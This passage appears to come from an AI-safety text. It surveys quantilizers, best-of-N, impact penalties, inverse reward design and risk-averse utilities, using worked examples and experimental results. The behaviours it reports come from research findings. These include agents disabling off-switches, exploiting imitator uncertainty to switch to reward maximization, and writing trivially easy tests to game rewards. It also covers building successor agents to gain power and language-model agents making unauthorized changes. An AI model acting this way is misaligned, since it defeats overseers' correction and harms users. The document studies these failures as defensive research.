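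Another common method, best-of-$N$, comes closer to quantilization. The reference model writes $N$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. An answer can be returned only if it is among the $N$ drafts, so best-of-$N$ raises its probability by a factor of at most $N$, and raises the expected hidden cost by at most the same factor. A quantilizer with $q=1/N$ has the same bound. In tests on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-$N$ came close to the highest reward possible for a given KL divergence, while three widely used training algorithms fell well short. But the model has to write $N$ answers for every one the system returns.

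### When the trusted policy is itself a guess

A reference model only imitates people, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio, Russell and a colleague, 2024) shows that this undermines the penalty. Suppose people would never take some action, but the imitator can't be sure of that and gives it a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that takes the action one time in a thousand has zero divergence from the imitator, even though its divergence from the people is infinite.

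Cohen and colleagues prove that the problem persists with an ideal Bayesian imitator, however much human behavior it has observed. When something unprecedented happens, such an imitator assigns some probability to people starting to behave quite differently, and it gives more weight to behavior that a short program can describe. Reward maximization is one such behavior, so the agent can wait for a new kind of event and then switch to a nearly optimal policy. The resulting KL divergence from the imitator depends roughly on the length of the description of the event and the goal.

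They looked for signs of this in a real language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a total KL budget of 20, it learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing either and earned a steady, neutral score. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. After that, staying silent added little because the reference model assigned further silence a higher probability. Agents with a budget of 10 did much the same, less consistently. When another language model compared transcripts, it rated the untrained model's teaching above that of the budget-20 agents 89 percent of the time.

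A budget of 10 allows a model to always do something that the reference model does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep answering a student with silence. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't confirm the whole theory, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

A quantilizer that learns its base distribution has the same weakness, since its factor of $1/q$ applies to the imitator's probabilities. Cohen and colleagues' proposed remedy would help it too. Their imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of the person assigns. With high probability, this is never more than the person's true probability, so a limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the person. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining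 probability. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently.

### What limited optimization costs

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), considers satisficers and quantilizers together and predicts that the drawbacks of each will outweigh the benefits, because they restrict an agent's planning and execution in harmless tasks as well as dangerous ones. The plan cites no experiment for this, and says that most methods of limiting optimization remain untested in the most advanced systems.

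The objection is strongest when the goal is to do better than people can. A quantilizer based on human play would have little chance of finding Move 37, the move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. The objection is weaker when the better human efforts would be good enough. In the two tasks that Monteiro Paes and colleagues studied, best-of-$N$ limited each output's probability without lowering reward much.

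DeepMind has worked more on limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train an agent on the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent gets no credit for the step's later results. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivially easy tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the measured reward but wrote better programs.

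MONA also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn excellent strategies that its overseer can't understand. It doesn't prevent an agent from exploiting an error in the reward for a single step, which is the case Taylor's bound covers. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA as preparation for systems much more capable than those of early 2025. They did not recommend it for the early 2025 systems, which they thought had limited capacity for harm.

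## Impact penalties: subtracting for change

A quantilizer needs a distribution of actions that its designers trust. An impact penalty lets an agent do things that people would never think of, as long as they leave the rest of the world much as it was. Let $u(a)$ be the utility of action $a$ according to the designers' function, and let $d(a)$ measure how much the action changes the world. The agent maximizes

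$$u(a)-\lambda\,d(a)$$

where $\lambda$ is a positive number that sets the price of each unit of change.

Designers hope such a penalty will spare them from listing everything the agent should leave alone. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine a powerful AI that filters spam by shutting down the internet, and another that cures a patient's cancer by destroying every cell in her body. Nobody could list all the exceptions in advance, and the list would have to grow as the AI became more powerful.

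In the trading example from the previous section, researching companies earned $8,000 and crashing the market earned $100,000. Suppose that buying shares in the ordinary way has an impact of 1 and a crash has an impact of 40. If $\lambda$ is 3 and utility is in thousands of dollars, research scores 5 and the crash scores −20, so the agent does research. But the agent still takes whichever option scores highest, so Goodhart's law applies to the impact measure too. If the measure wrongly rated the crash's impact at 10 instead of 40, the crash would score 70 and the agent would choose it.

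*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested that uncertainty about the objective could produce a similar penalty if, under the agent's prior, random changes were more likely to be bad than good. Most proposals instead define the penalty directly.

### The baseline

To measure change, designers need a baseline, a state of the world to compare the actual one with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare three:

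- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since it began.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing at the latest step, after acting as it did until then.

Krakovna and colleagues show the differences with a conveyor belt in a gridworld, a simple simulated grid. In one version, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent only has to reach a goal square, which it can do equally fast with or without touching the dish. When the person eats the sushi, the world moves irreversibly away from its starting state. An agent with the starting-state baseline can therefore lower its penalty by knocking the dish off the belt before the person can eat it. They call this interference. In both inaction baselines, the person also eats the sushi, so the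 agent has no reason to interfere.

In another version, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent has 20 steps and earns 50 for taking the vase off. The starting-state baseline works well here because the vase was whole at the start, but the inaction baseline doesn't, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

Suppose the agent loses 1 point at every step where the vase's condition differs from the baseline, and the vase would have broken at step 5. If the agent rescues the vase and leaves it alone, it loses points for steps 5 to 20 and ends up with 50 − 16 = 34. If the agent collects its reward and puts the vase back, and the vase breaks at step 8, it loses points only for steps 5 to 7 and ends up with 50 − 3 = 47. So the agent rescues the vase and then destroys it, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

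The stepwise baseline removes this incentive by penalizing each action once. The penalty is 1 for taking off the vase, which would otherwise have broken, and another 1 for putting it back. The agent gets 49 if it leaves the rescued vase alone and 48 if it puts the vase back.

This calculation has to account for delayed effects. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the future in which the agent takes the action and then does nothing with the future in which it does nothing from the start.

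### Three measures of change

Armstrong and Levinstein use an inaction baseline in which nobody ever turned the AI on. To give this event some probability, they suggest sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. They then describe the world by millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. If $v$ is a complete set of values for these variables, the impact is

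$$d=\max_v\big|P(v\mid\text{on})-P(v\mid\text{off})\big|$$

The variables don't have to be important in themselves, because an AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing some of them.

The measure compares probabilities because small actions can have large effects that nobody could predict. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that serves a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits, which leads him to swing a close election. The AI could not have predicted how the breakfast would affect the election, so its probabilities hardly changed.

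This particular formula needs repair, however. Suppose there are 100 independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way without the AI, and the AI takes control of one of them. Each combination of values had probability $2^{-100}$ and now has either double that or zero. The formula gives an impact of $2^{-100}$, although the AI has determined one of the variables. Comparing the variables one at a time would give 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the formula might also work.

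A low-impact AI would also refuse to do anything important, such as deflecting an asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest using two AIs, each of which supplies one coordinate for aiming a laser at the asteroid and cares only about worlds in which the other AI is off. In those worlds the laser misses because it lacks the other coordinate, so supplying the right number has little impact. Both AIs are in fact on, so the laser hits. This method fails if the AIs can see each other, because each would then act on an assumption it knows to be false.

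Krakovna and colleagues measure change by what the agent can no longer bring about. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor of at most 1. The simplest penalty would be $1-R(x;b)$, where $x$ is the current state and $b$ the baseline. But this reaches its maximum after any irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Their alternative, relative reachability, averages the loss over all states:

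$$d_{RR}(x;b)=\frac1{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\{R(b;s)-R(x;s),\,0\}$$

Suppose a room has three vases, each whole or broken, and let $\gamma=1$ so that only the possibility of reaching a state matters. All eight states are reachable while the vases are whole. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable states, for an impact of 0.5, and breaking all three leaves one, for an impact of 0.875. The measure distinguishes the two cases, but it penalizes breaking the first vase heavily. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking one has an impact of 0.5, and breaking the other ninety-nine adds less than 0.5 in total.

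Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its main one. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward it could expect on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursued that goal as well as possible. With $\varnothing$ for doing nothing, the impact is

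$$d_{AUP}(s,a)=\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose a factory robot has two auxiliary goals on which it could score 10 and 6 if it did nothing now. An action that changes these scores to 4 and 9 has an impact of (6 + 3)/16, or about 0.56.

Turner and colleagues assume that designers will get the reward function wrong and correct it later. The correction does no good if the robot has already broken the equipment. The right goal doesn't have to be in the auxiliary set, since an action that ruins the robot's ability to pursue many goals probably affects the right one too.

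AUP counts gains in ability as well as losses. This matters when someone is about to shut the agent down, because disabling the off-switch would improve the agent's prospects on almost every goal. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize disabling the switch.

*Towards a New Impact Measure*, an earlier proposal for AUP, proves that an agent can't change its ability to achieve its own goal without changing its ability to achieve some other goal. So if the auxiliary set contained every computable utility function, useful actions would always have some impact. A real agent can consider only a few goals, and the theorem does not guarantee that the affected goal will be among them.

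### Results in simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baselines and measures on the sushi and vase worlds and on a third, in which the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck. A score of 1 means the desired behavior and 0 the unwanted one. Relative reachability with a discount factor of 0.99 gave these results, where "high" means close to 1:

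| | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Starting state | 0 | high | high |
| Inaction | high | 0 | high |
| Stepwise inaction | high | high | high |

AUP with the stepwise baseline also did well in all three worlds. The simple reachability penalty scored 0 on the box with every baseline, because pushing the box in either direction is irreversible.

For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a hidden score of what the designers really wanted. The experiments therefore show that a good $\lambda$ existed in these worlds, but not that designers could have found it without such a score.

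Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds, in which the agent might trap a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, return a rescued vase to the belt, or stop a pallet on its way to someone. They also tested versions of AUP with one design choice changed:

| Agent | Unwanted behavior |
|---|---|
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | off-switch, vase |
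| AUP, starting-state baseline | off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, inaction baseline | vase |
| AUP, losses only | off-switch |
| AUP, without looking several steps ahead | off-switch |
| Full AUP | none |

Surprisingly, the agent avoided trapping the crate even though the auxiliary goals were random and contained no information about what the designers wanted. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 of these goals, but five were enough. They infer that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together.

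These worlds were tiny, and *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) said that both measures needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. It introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns reward for building or removing certain patterns. It should leave existing green patterns alone, although disturbing them doesn't affect its reward.

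Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, ran AUP on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal, which they derived from a neural network's one-number summary of what the agent saw. They compared it with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 27.8% | higher |
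| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

This was progress from gridworlds with dozens of states to worlds with billions. But the agents faced the same levels in testing as in training, and side effects tended to increase when they trained on more levels. Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals also did worse than agents with one, though more goals should have helped, and Turner and colleagues could not fully explain why.

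### Side effects in language-model agents

Researchers have mostly measured side effects in language-model agents rather than training the agents with a general penalty. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2 percent of all runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that counted as successful, the models made changes that the user had not authorized. For example, a model asked to reply to a customer about an outage might also comment on the company's internal ticket. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and had little relation to how many tasks a model completed.

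Many of these changes followed ambiguous requests, such as an instruction to forward Alice's email when two emails matched. The models acted without asking in 38.8 percent of such cases, even though they were instructed to ask. On the unambiguous tasks, only 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change. A prompt requiring confirmation reduced unauthorized changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but their task completion rates fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. The study did not measure how much harm the changes would have done. Models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are also no longer the strongest.

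Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, label each of an agent's tools by whether it computes something, reads data, makes a change that can be corrected, or makes one that can't be undone. Sending an email can't be undone because the recipients will have read it. In their test, a small language model made 94 deletions and sends without the required confirmation. Training taught it to confirm before using familiar tools, but it did so much less often with new ones. They also cite ClawsBench, another 2026 test, in which 7 to 33 percent of runs in simulated office software included unsafe actions.

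In both studies, people supply something like a baseline and a measure case by case, as a list of authorized changes or a label on each tool. That is feasible for office software, but an impact penalty is meant to work where nobody has provided such a list or labels.

### Setting the price

The right $\lambda$ depends on the units of both utility and impact, and small changes in $\lambda$ can matter. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal earns 1 and usually ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The impact of finishing is therefore 1, and the net reward is $1-\lambda$, so an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes. In SafeLife, an agent with too high a $\lambda$ stopped moving.

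Designers could start with a $\lambda$ so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that after a million harmless reductions, the next one might take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make the same point about any fixed step size.

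Lowering $\lambda$ in smaller steps doesn't always help. In the trading example, the impact measure is 10 for the crash and 1 for research. The agent prefers research to holding cash only when $\lambda$ is below 8, but once $\lambda$ is below 10, it prefers crashing the market to both. As the designers lower $\lambda$, the agent therefore goes from holding cash to crashing the market, and no value of $\lambda$ makes it do research.

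Armstrong and Levinstein recommend a utility function with an upper limit that is fairly easy to approach. In the example, if profits above $10,000 add no utility, the crash scores $10-10\lambda$ and research scores $8-\lambda$. Research then scores highest for any $\lambda$ between about 0.2 and 8. A cap alone did not stop the paperclip maker from taking over factories to make success more certain, but combined with a penalty it leaves much more room for error in $\lambda$.

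*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP's penalty to language-model agents. During use, the method raises $\lambda$ after a violation and lowers it otherwise, to keep the violation rate near a chosen target. This is a sensible way to control frequent, minor harms, but it can't help with a catastrophe that happens once.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* avoids the trade-off by giving a version of AUP's penalty so much weight that no task reward can outweigh it. The agent then can't accept even a small measured impact in return for a large benefit.

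### When doing nothing does harm

An inaction baseline treats doing nothing as safe. Lindner and colleagues object that a car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash. Krakovna and colleagues describe a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at almost any moment would cause a crash. Under the stepwise baseline, an agent that spills coffee in the car receives no penalty, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway. Continuing to follow the road would be a better default, but designers would have to define one for each task.

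The stepwise baseline can also discourage an agent from cleaning up after itself. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The penalty for the broken vase applies when the agent opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't cancel it. The inaction baseline would give the agent a reason to close the door, but it would also give an agent that rescued a vase from the belt a reason to put it back. Lindner and colleagues conclude that designers need a baseline that lets the agent undo the means to its task without undoing the results, and they consider this problem unsolved.

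Chaotic environments are a problem for both inaction baselines. Moving around a room alters the weather weeks later, and an agent that could predict such effects in detail would find that every action had a large impact. A more capable agent might therefore be less willing to act. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did, so that disturbances from other sources mask the agent's trivial effects. This should help with effects the agent can't foresee, but an agent with near-perfect foresight would still need a measure that counted hurricanes but not harmless changes in the weather.

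### Whether human values come back in

A measure that ignored the weather would already contain a judgment about what matters. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. If one process releases ten tons of oxygen and another releases five tons of poison, the AI chooses the poison. Changing the penalty weight $\lambda$ can shut the plant down, but it can't make the AI prefer the oxygen. A penalty on change would also discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

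Purely physical measures do even worse. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) retells an argument about an AI that discovers its actions have pushed the Earth slightly off balance, which will significantly change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, this would be a far larger impact than killing everyone on Earth. Designers can correct the measure only by deciding that human lives matter more than orbits, which brings them back to specifying values.

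*Towards a New Impact Measure* offers a partial solution by measuring changes in the agent's own power, meaning its ability to achieve many kinds of goals. Designers don't need to know what people value to recognize that an agent in control of every factory could do better at almost any goal. A change that large should be detectable even with randomly chosen auxiliary goals. Unlike an assistance game, the method also needs no model of how people behave. If most catastrophes require an agent to gain a great deal of power first, designers could prevent those catastrophes without solving the problem of human values.

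This is a good reply when the danger is a takeover, but it does little about the chemical plant, because releasing poison may leave the AI as powerful as before. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in their SafeLife study that an agent's effects on distant parts of the world might not show up in its auxiliary goals. To protect people far away, someone would have to choose auxiliary goals that depend on what happens to those people, which again requires knowing what matters.

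Naiff and Goel review an argument that an agent could also gain power indirectly, by building a second agent to act in its place. A penalty on gained abilities gives it a reason to do so, since the second agent can gather power while the first one's own abilities barely change. Designers could remove this incentive by penalizing only lost abilities, as relative reachability does, but in the gridworlds the agents penalized this way disabled their off-switches.

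## Deriving caution from uncertainty about the objective

Designers add a quantilizer's limits or an impact penalty because they expect the proxy to be wrong. An agent that is uncertain about its objective expects this too, so it might arrive at similar limits on its own. Researchers have derived three kinds of caution this way: avoiding unfamiliar situations, quantilizing, and keeping options open. Keeping options open follows from averaging over possible utility functions, as Russell's agent does. To derive the other two, researchers have the agent plan for the worst utility function it considers possible instead of averaging.

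### A written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot treat this function as evidence about what its designer wants. In the paper's example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function that works well on maps with dirt, grass and targets. The robot then meets lava, which Alice never thought about, so her function gives lava an arbitrary value. A robot that treats the function as its fixed objective drives through the lava if that route is shorter.

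The robot in their proposal assumes that Alice's function leads to good behavior on the training maps. Rewards are weighted sums of features, such as the number of squares of each terrain on a route. Let $w$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the weights Alice wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ the average feature totals of a robot that follows $\tilde w$ in training. The probability that Alice would write $\tilde w$ is proportional to $e^{\beta w\cdot\tilde\phi}$, where $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing reward functions. By Bayes' rule, the robot's posterior is

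$$P(w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{e^{\beta w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

where $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every function Alice could have written.

The training maps contain no lava, so the lava total is 0 whichever function Alice writes. The lava weight therefore has no effect on the exponential or $Z(w)$. If the robot's prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its posterior for that weight is the same as its prior, whatever number Alice wrote for lava.

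Calculating $Z(w)$ exactly is intractable, because the robot would have to plan a route for every function Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of functions, and the other sums over possible routes, which amounts to pretending that Alice gave $\beta$ demonstrations of good behavior.

The same inference helps when two measures agree in training but disagree later. Suppose the robot has two terrain sensors, and Alice's function uses only the first. Both sensors were right on every training map, so a function that used the second would have worked equally well. If the first sensor reads "target" on a new square and the second reads "grass," the robot can't tell which reading Alice cares about.

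### Why the average may not avoid the lava

Suppose the robot thinks that crossing the lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and that the shortcut across it saves 1 point compared with a detour worth 0. The shortcut is then worth 11 or −9. Its average is 1, so a robot that maximizes expected utility crosses the lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognize this problem in an appendix. By the averaging result, planning for the expected reward would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve." They therefore change the rule. The robot draws several sets of weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$ from its posterior and picks the route $\xi$ with the best worst case:

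$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\min_i\,w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

Here $\phi(\xi)$ stands for the route's feature totals. The shortcut's worst case is −9 and the detour's is 0, so the robot takes the detour.

A robot that averages could avoid the lava for other reasons. Its prior might make unknown terrain more likely to be harmful than helpful. If crossing the lava is worth 5 or −10, for example, the shortcut averages −1.5. The robot could also ask Alice. With the original numbers, it would take the shortcut only if she said the lava was good, which raises its expected utility from 1 to 5.5. It should ask unless asking would reduce its utility by more than 4.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such questions to be key to dealing with misspecified objectives. Worst-case planning is most useful when there is nobody to ask and no good reason to expect unknown things to be bad.

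The paper acknowledges that the worst-case rule has a drawback. A robot that avoids lava because it has never seen any will avoid a giant pot of gold for the same reason.

### Tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. In the simpler tests, the robot had either a feature that identified lava or the two sensors described above. In both cases, the worst-case robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally.

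In a harder test, the robot had no feature for lava and received 50 noisy numbers for each square. The designer fitted a reward function to 1,000 examples of the familiar terrains, with a value of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The worst-case robot still avoided lava, because the examples were also consistent with reward functions that penalized lava. The method did much worse when the reward depended on a classifier that could only label squares as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label a lava square as a target before the robot started planning.

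The worst-case rule worked better when the robot took the minimum separately at each step instead of once for the whole route. The rule also needed a common zero point for all the candidate reward functions. In the lava example, adding 20 to both routes under the second candidate doesn't change which route scores higher under that candidate. But the shortcut is then worth 11 under both candidates, while the detour is worth 0 under the first and 20 under the second. The worst case is now 11 for the shortcut and 0 for the detour, so the robot drives into the lava. The same addition would not change the choice of an agent that averages over the candidates.

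If designers give a default option a value of 0 under every candidate objective, the robot will leave that option only for one that scores higher under every candidate. The zero point then works much like the baseline of an impact penalty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three zero points, and the average behavior on the training map worked best. They suspect this was because the test maps usually had a route similar to those in training.

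In his 2021 dissertation, Hadfield-Menell relates the rule to value-at-risk, a measure based on a low percentile of the possible results. The larger the sample, the lower the percentile. A candidate with a probability of 1 percent appears in about 10 percent of samples of size 10, but in 63 percent of samples of size 100. So a designer who draws a larger sample gets a more cautious robot, even if the robot's beliefs stay the same.

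Another option is to penalize variation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the goal as choosing actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled weights. But a penalty on variance can make an agent reject an action that is better than doing nothing under every candidate objective. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and an action is worth 1 or 11 with equal probability. The action has a mean of 6 and a variance of 25. Subtracting the variance from the mean gives −19, so the agent does nothing. Under the worst-case rule, the action is worth 1, so the agent takes it.

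The inference can also be useful without worst-case planning. In a study in the dissertation, 30 people wrote reward functions for five maps, either one function for all five or a separate one for each. Inverse reward design combined the separate functions, and the robot planned with the average of its posterior. On new maps, this robot lost significantly less reward than one using the single function. People also spent less time on the separate functions and rated that process easier to use (5.49 against 2.35). A study with 60 people and a simulated robot arm had similar results. Averaging probably worked well here because each map could supply evidence that the others lacked, whereas none of Alice's maps had any lava.

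### An adversary behind the proxy

Taylor derived the quantilizer from a different worst case. Let $U$ be the proxy utility and $V$ the true utility. The designers trust the proxy for ordinary actions, so they assume that the average gap between $U$ and $V$ under the base distribution $\gamma$ is at most $k$. Within that limit, an adversary chooses $V$ to hurt the agent as much as possible. The agent chooses a probability distribution $p$ over actions, and the adversary knows $p$ but not which action the agent will draw. The agent's problem is

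$$\max_p\ \min_V\ \mathbb{E}_p[V(a)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[|U(a)-V(a)|\big]\le k$$

The agent can also do nothing and get 0. The solution takes four steps:

1. The adversary never makes $V$ higher than $U$, since that would help the agent and use up some of the permitted error. The difference $c=U-V$ is therefore a hidden cost that is never negative and averages at most $k$ under $\gamma$.
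2. The adversary can do the most damage by putting the whole cost on one action. That action can cost as much as $k/\gamma(a)$, and the agent takes it with probability $p(a)$, so the expected loss is $k\,p(a)/\gamma(a)$. The adversary picks the action for which $p(a)/\gamma(a)$ is highest.
3. Call that highest ratio $1/q$. The agent can then be sure of $\mathbb{E}_p[U]-k/q$. For a given $q$, it does best as a $q$-quantilizer, which earns the most expected proxy utility within that limit.
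4. The agent chooses the $q$ that gives the highest guarantee, or does nothing if every guarantee is negative.

In the trading example, ordinary investors crash the market 0.01 percent of the time and cause a million dollars of hidden harm when they do, so $k$ is $100. The best $q$ is then 0.2, which guarantees about $7,500 after hidden costs, compared with $7,100 for the 0.1-quantilizer and $4,000 for the imitator. If $k$ were $1,000, the best $q$ would be 0.7, and the agent would often buy index funds. If $k$ were above about $4,100, the agent would do nothing.

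Choosing at random protects the agent because the adversary doesn't know which strategy to make costly. Suppose "research" consists of a thousand different strategies, each with a base probability of about 0.02 percent. If the agent always used the same strategy, the adversary could make that strategy cost $500,000. With $q=0.2$, the agent chooses at random among all thousand and expects to lose at most $500.

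An agent that averaged over possible hidden costs would have no reason to choose at random. If it gave the million-dollar harm a probability below about 9 percent, it would crash the market every time, because the $100,000 profit minus the expected harm would exceed the $8,000 from research.

The adversary needs a limit, since otherwise no strategy could guarantee anything. *when to use quantilization* justifies the limit by arguing that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out mistakes they often make themselves. That is reasonable for common mistakes, but the average error also depends on rare disasters. If the designers set $k$ to $5 instead of $100, the agent crashes the market with certainty, because it calculates that the crash will earn at least $50,000 even in the worst case. This error would be easy to make, since a sample of 1,000 investors'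 plans would contain no crashes about nine times out of ten. The derivation protects designers who don't know where the proxy is wrong only if they know how wrong it is on average.

### Keeping options open

An agent that expects to learn its objective later has a reason to keep its options open until then. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study an assistance game in which the human reveals the true reward function at some later time and the agent can learn nothing about it before that. Let $\bar R$ be the average of the possible reward functions and $V_R(s)$ the most reward the agent could get from state $s$ if $R$ were the true one. If the human reveals the answer with probability $p$ at each step, the agent should act as if each state were worth

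$$(1-p)\,\bar R(s)+p\,\mathbb{E}_R[V_R(s)]$$

with a correspondingly lower discount factor.

Suppose a robot can push a box into a corner for an average reward of 1 now, and could then earn an average of 4 once it knows the objective. If it goes around the box instead, these averages are 0.8 and 6. When $p$ is 0.1, pushing scores 1.30 and going around scores 1.32, so the robot goes around. When $p$ is 0.05, the scores are 1.15 and 1.06, so it pushes the box. A robot that never expects to learn the objective considers only $\bar R$, as in the averaging result.

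The robot maximizes expected utility and keeps its options open because it expects to use them. This kind of caution doesn't require an adversary or a worst-case rule.

The same policy also maximizes something that looks like an impact penalty:

$$\bar R(s)-\frac{p}{1-p}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R(s^{\varnothing})-V_R(s)\big]$$

Here $s^{\varnothing}$ is the state the robot would be in if it had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. If chance affects that state, the formula uses the average. The penalty weight $\lambda$ is now $p/(1-p)$, which is about 0.11 if the chance of learning the objective is 10 percent per step and 1 if it is 50 percent. This gives designers a principled way to set $\lambda$, which was otherwise hard to choose.

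But the derivation doesn't justify the rest of the penalty. The robot's actions have no effect on $V_R(s^{\varnothing})$, so removing this baseline would leave its choices unchanged. The formula also rewards gains in ability, whereas attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes them, and this penalty protects the off-switch.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trying to maximize its own abilities might stop people from correcting it. Their proofs avoid this by assuming that the agent can't influence when the human reveals the objective. They call the choice of baseline and the treatment of gains "more of an art than a science," and have not derived any existing penalty from their game.

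They also tested whether AUP serves this purpose in two gridworlds, with the objective revealed halfway through. Across 1,000 random objectives, the AUP agent did better than an agent without a penalty 78 percent of the time in a world with a box it could trap, but only 49 percent of the time in a world with a person it could bump into. They don't know why the results differ, but one possible reason is that bumping into someone barely limits what the agent can do afterwards.

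An agent whose penalty fell when it lost abilities followed the same policies as the AUP agent, so these worlds are too simple to show which form of penalty is best. The evidence supports avoiding irreversible actions as a hedge, but not everything an impact penalty does.

### Caution about resources

Forethought proposes building caution into an AI's utility function by making utility level off as wealth grows, with $u(w)=1-e^{-\alpha w}$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and wealth in dollars, such an AI prefers $40 for certain to an even chance of $100 or nothing, because the first has a utility of 0.33 and the second an expected utility of 0.32. The AI still maximizes expected utility and, unlike an agent that follows Buchak's theory, satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so the usual money pumps don't work on it. In a reply to a reader, Forethought contrasts this proposal with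 quantilization and adds that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

An AI that follows this particular curve accepts the same bets whether it has $1 or $1 million, so it doesn't become bolder as it gets richer. Trainers can also tell which choice to reward without knowing how much the AI thinks it owns.

The designers don't know whether training has given the AI the right goal, and they want some protection if it hasn't. The AI itself doesn't have to be uncertain about its objective.

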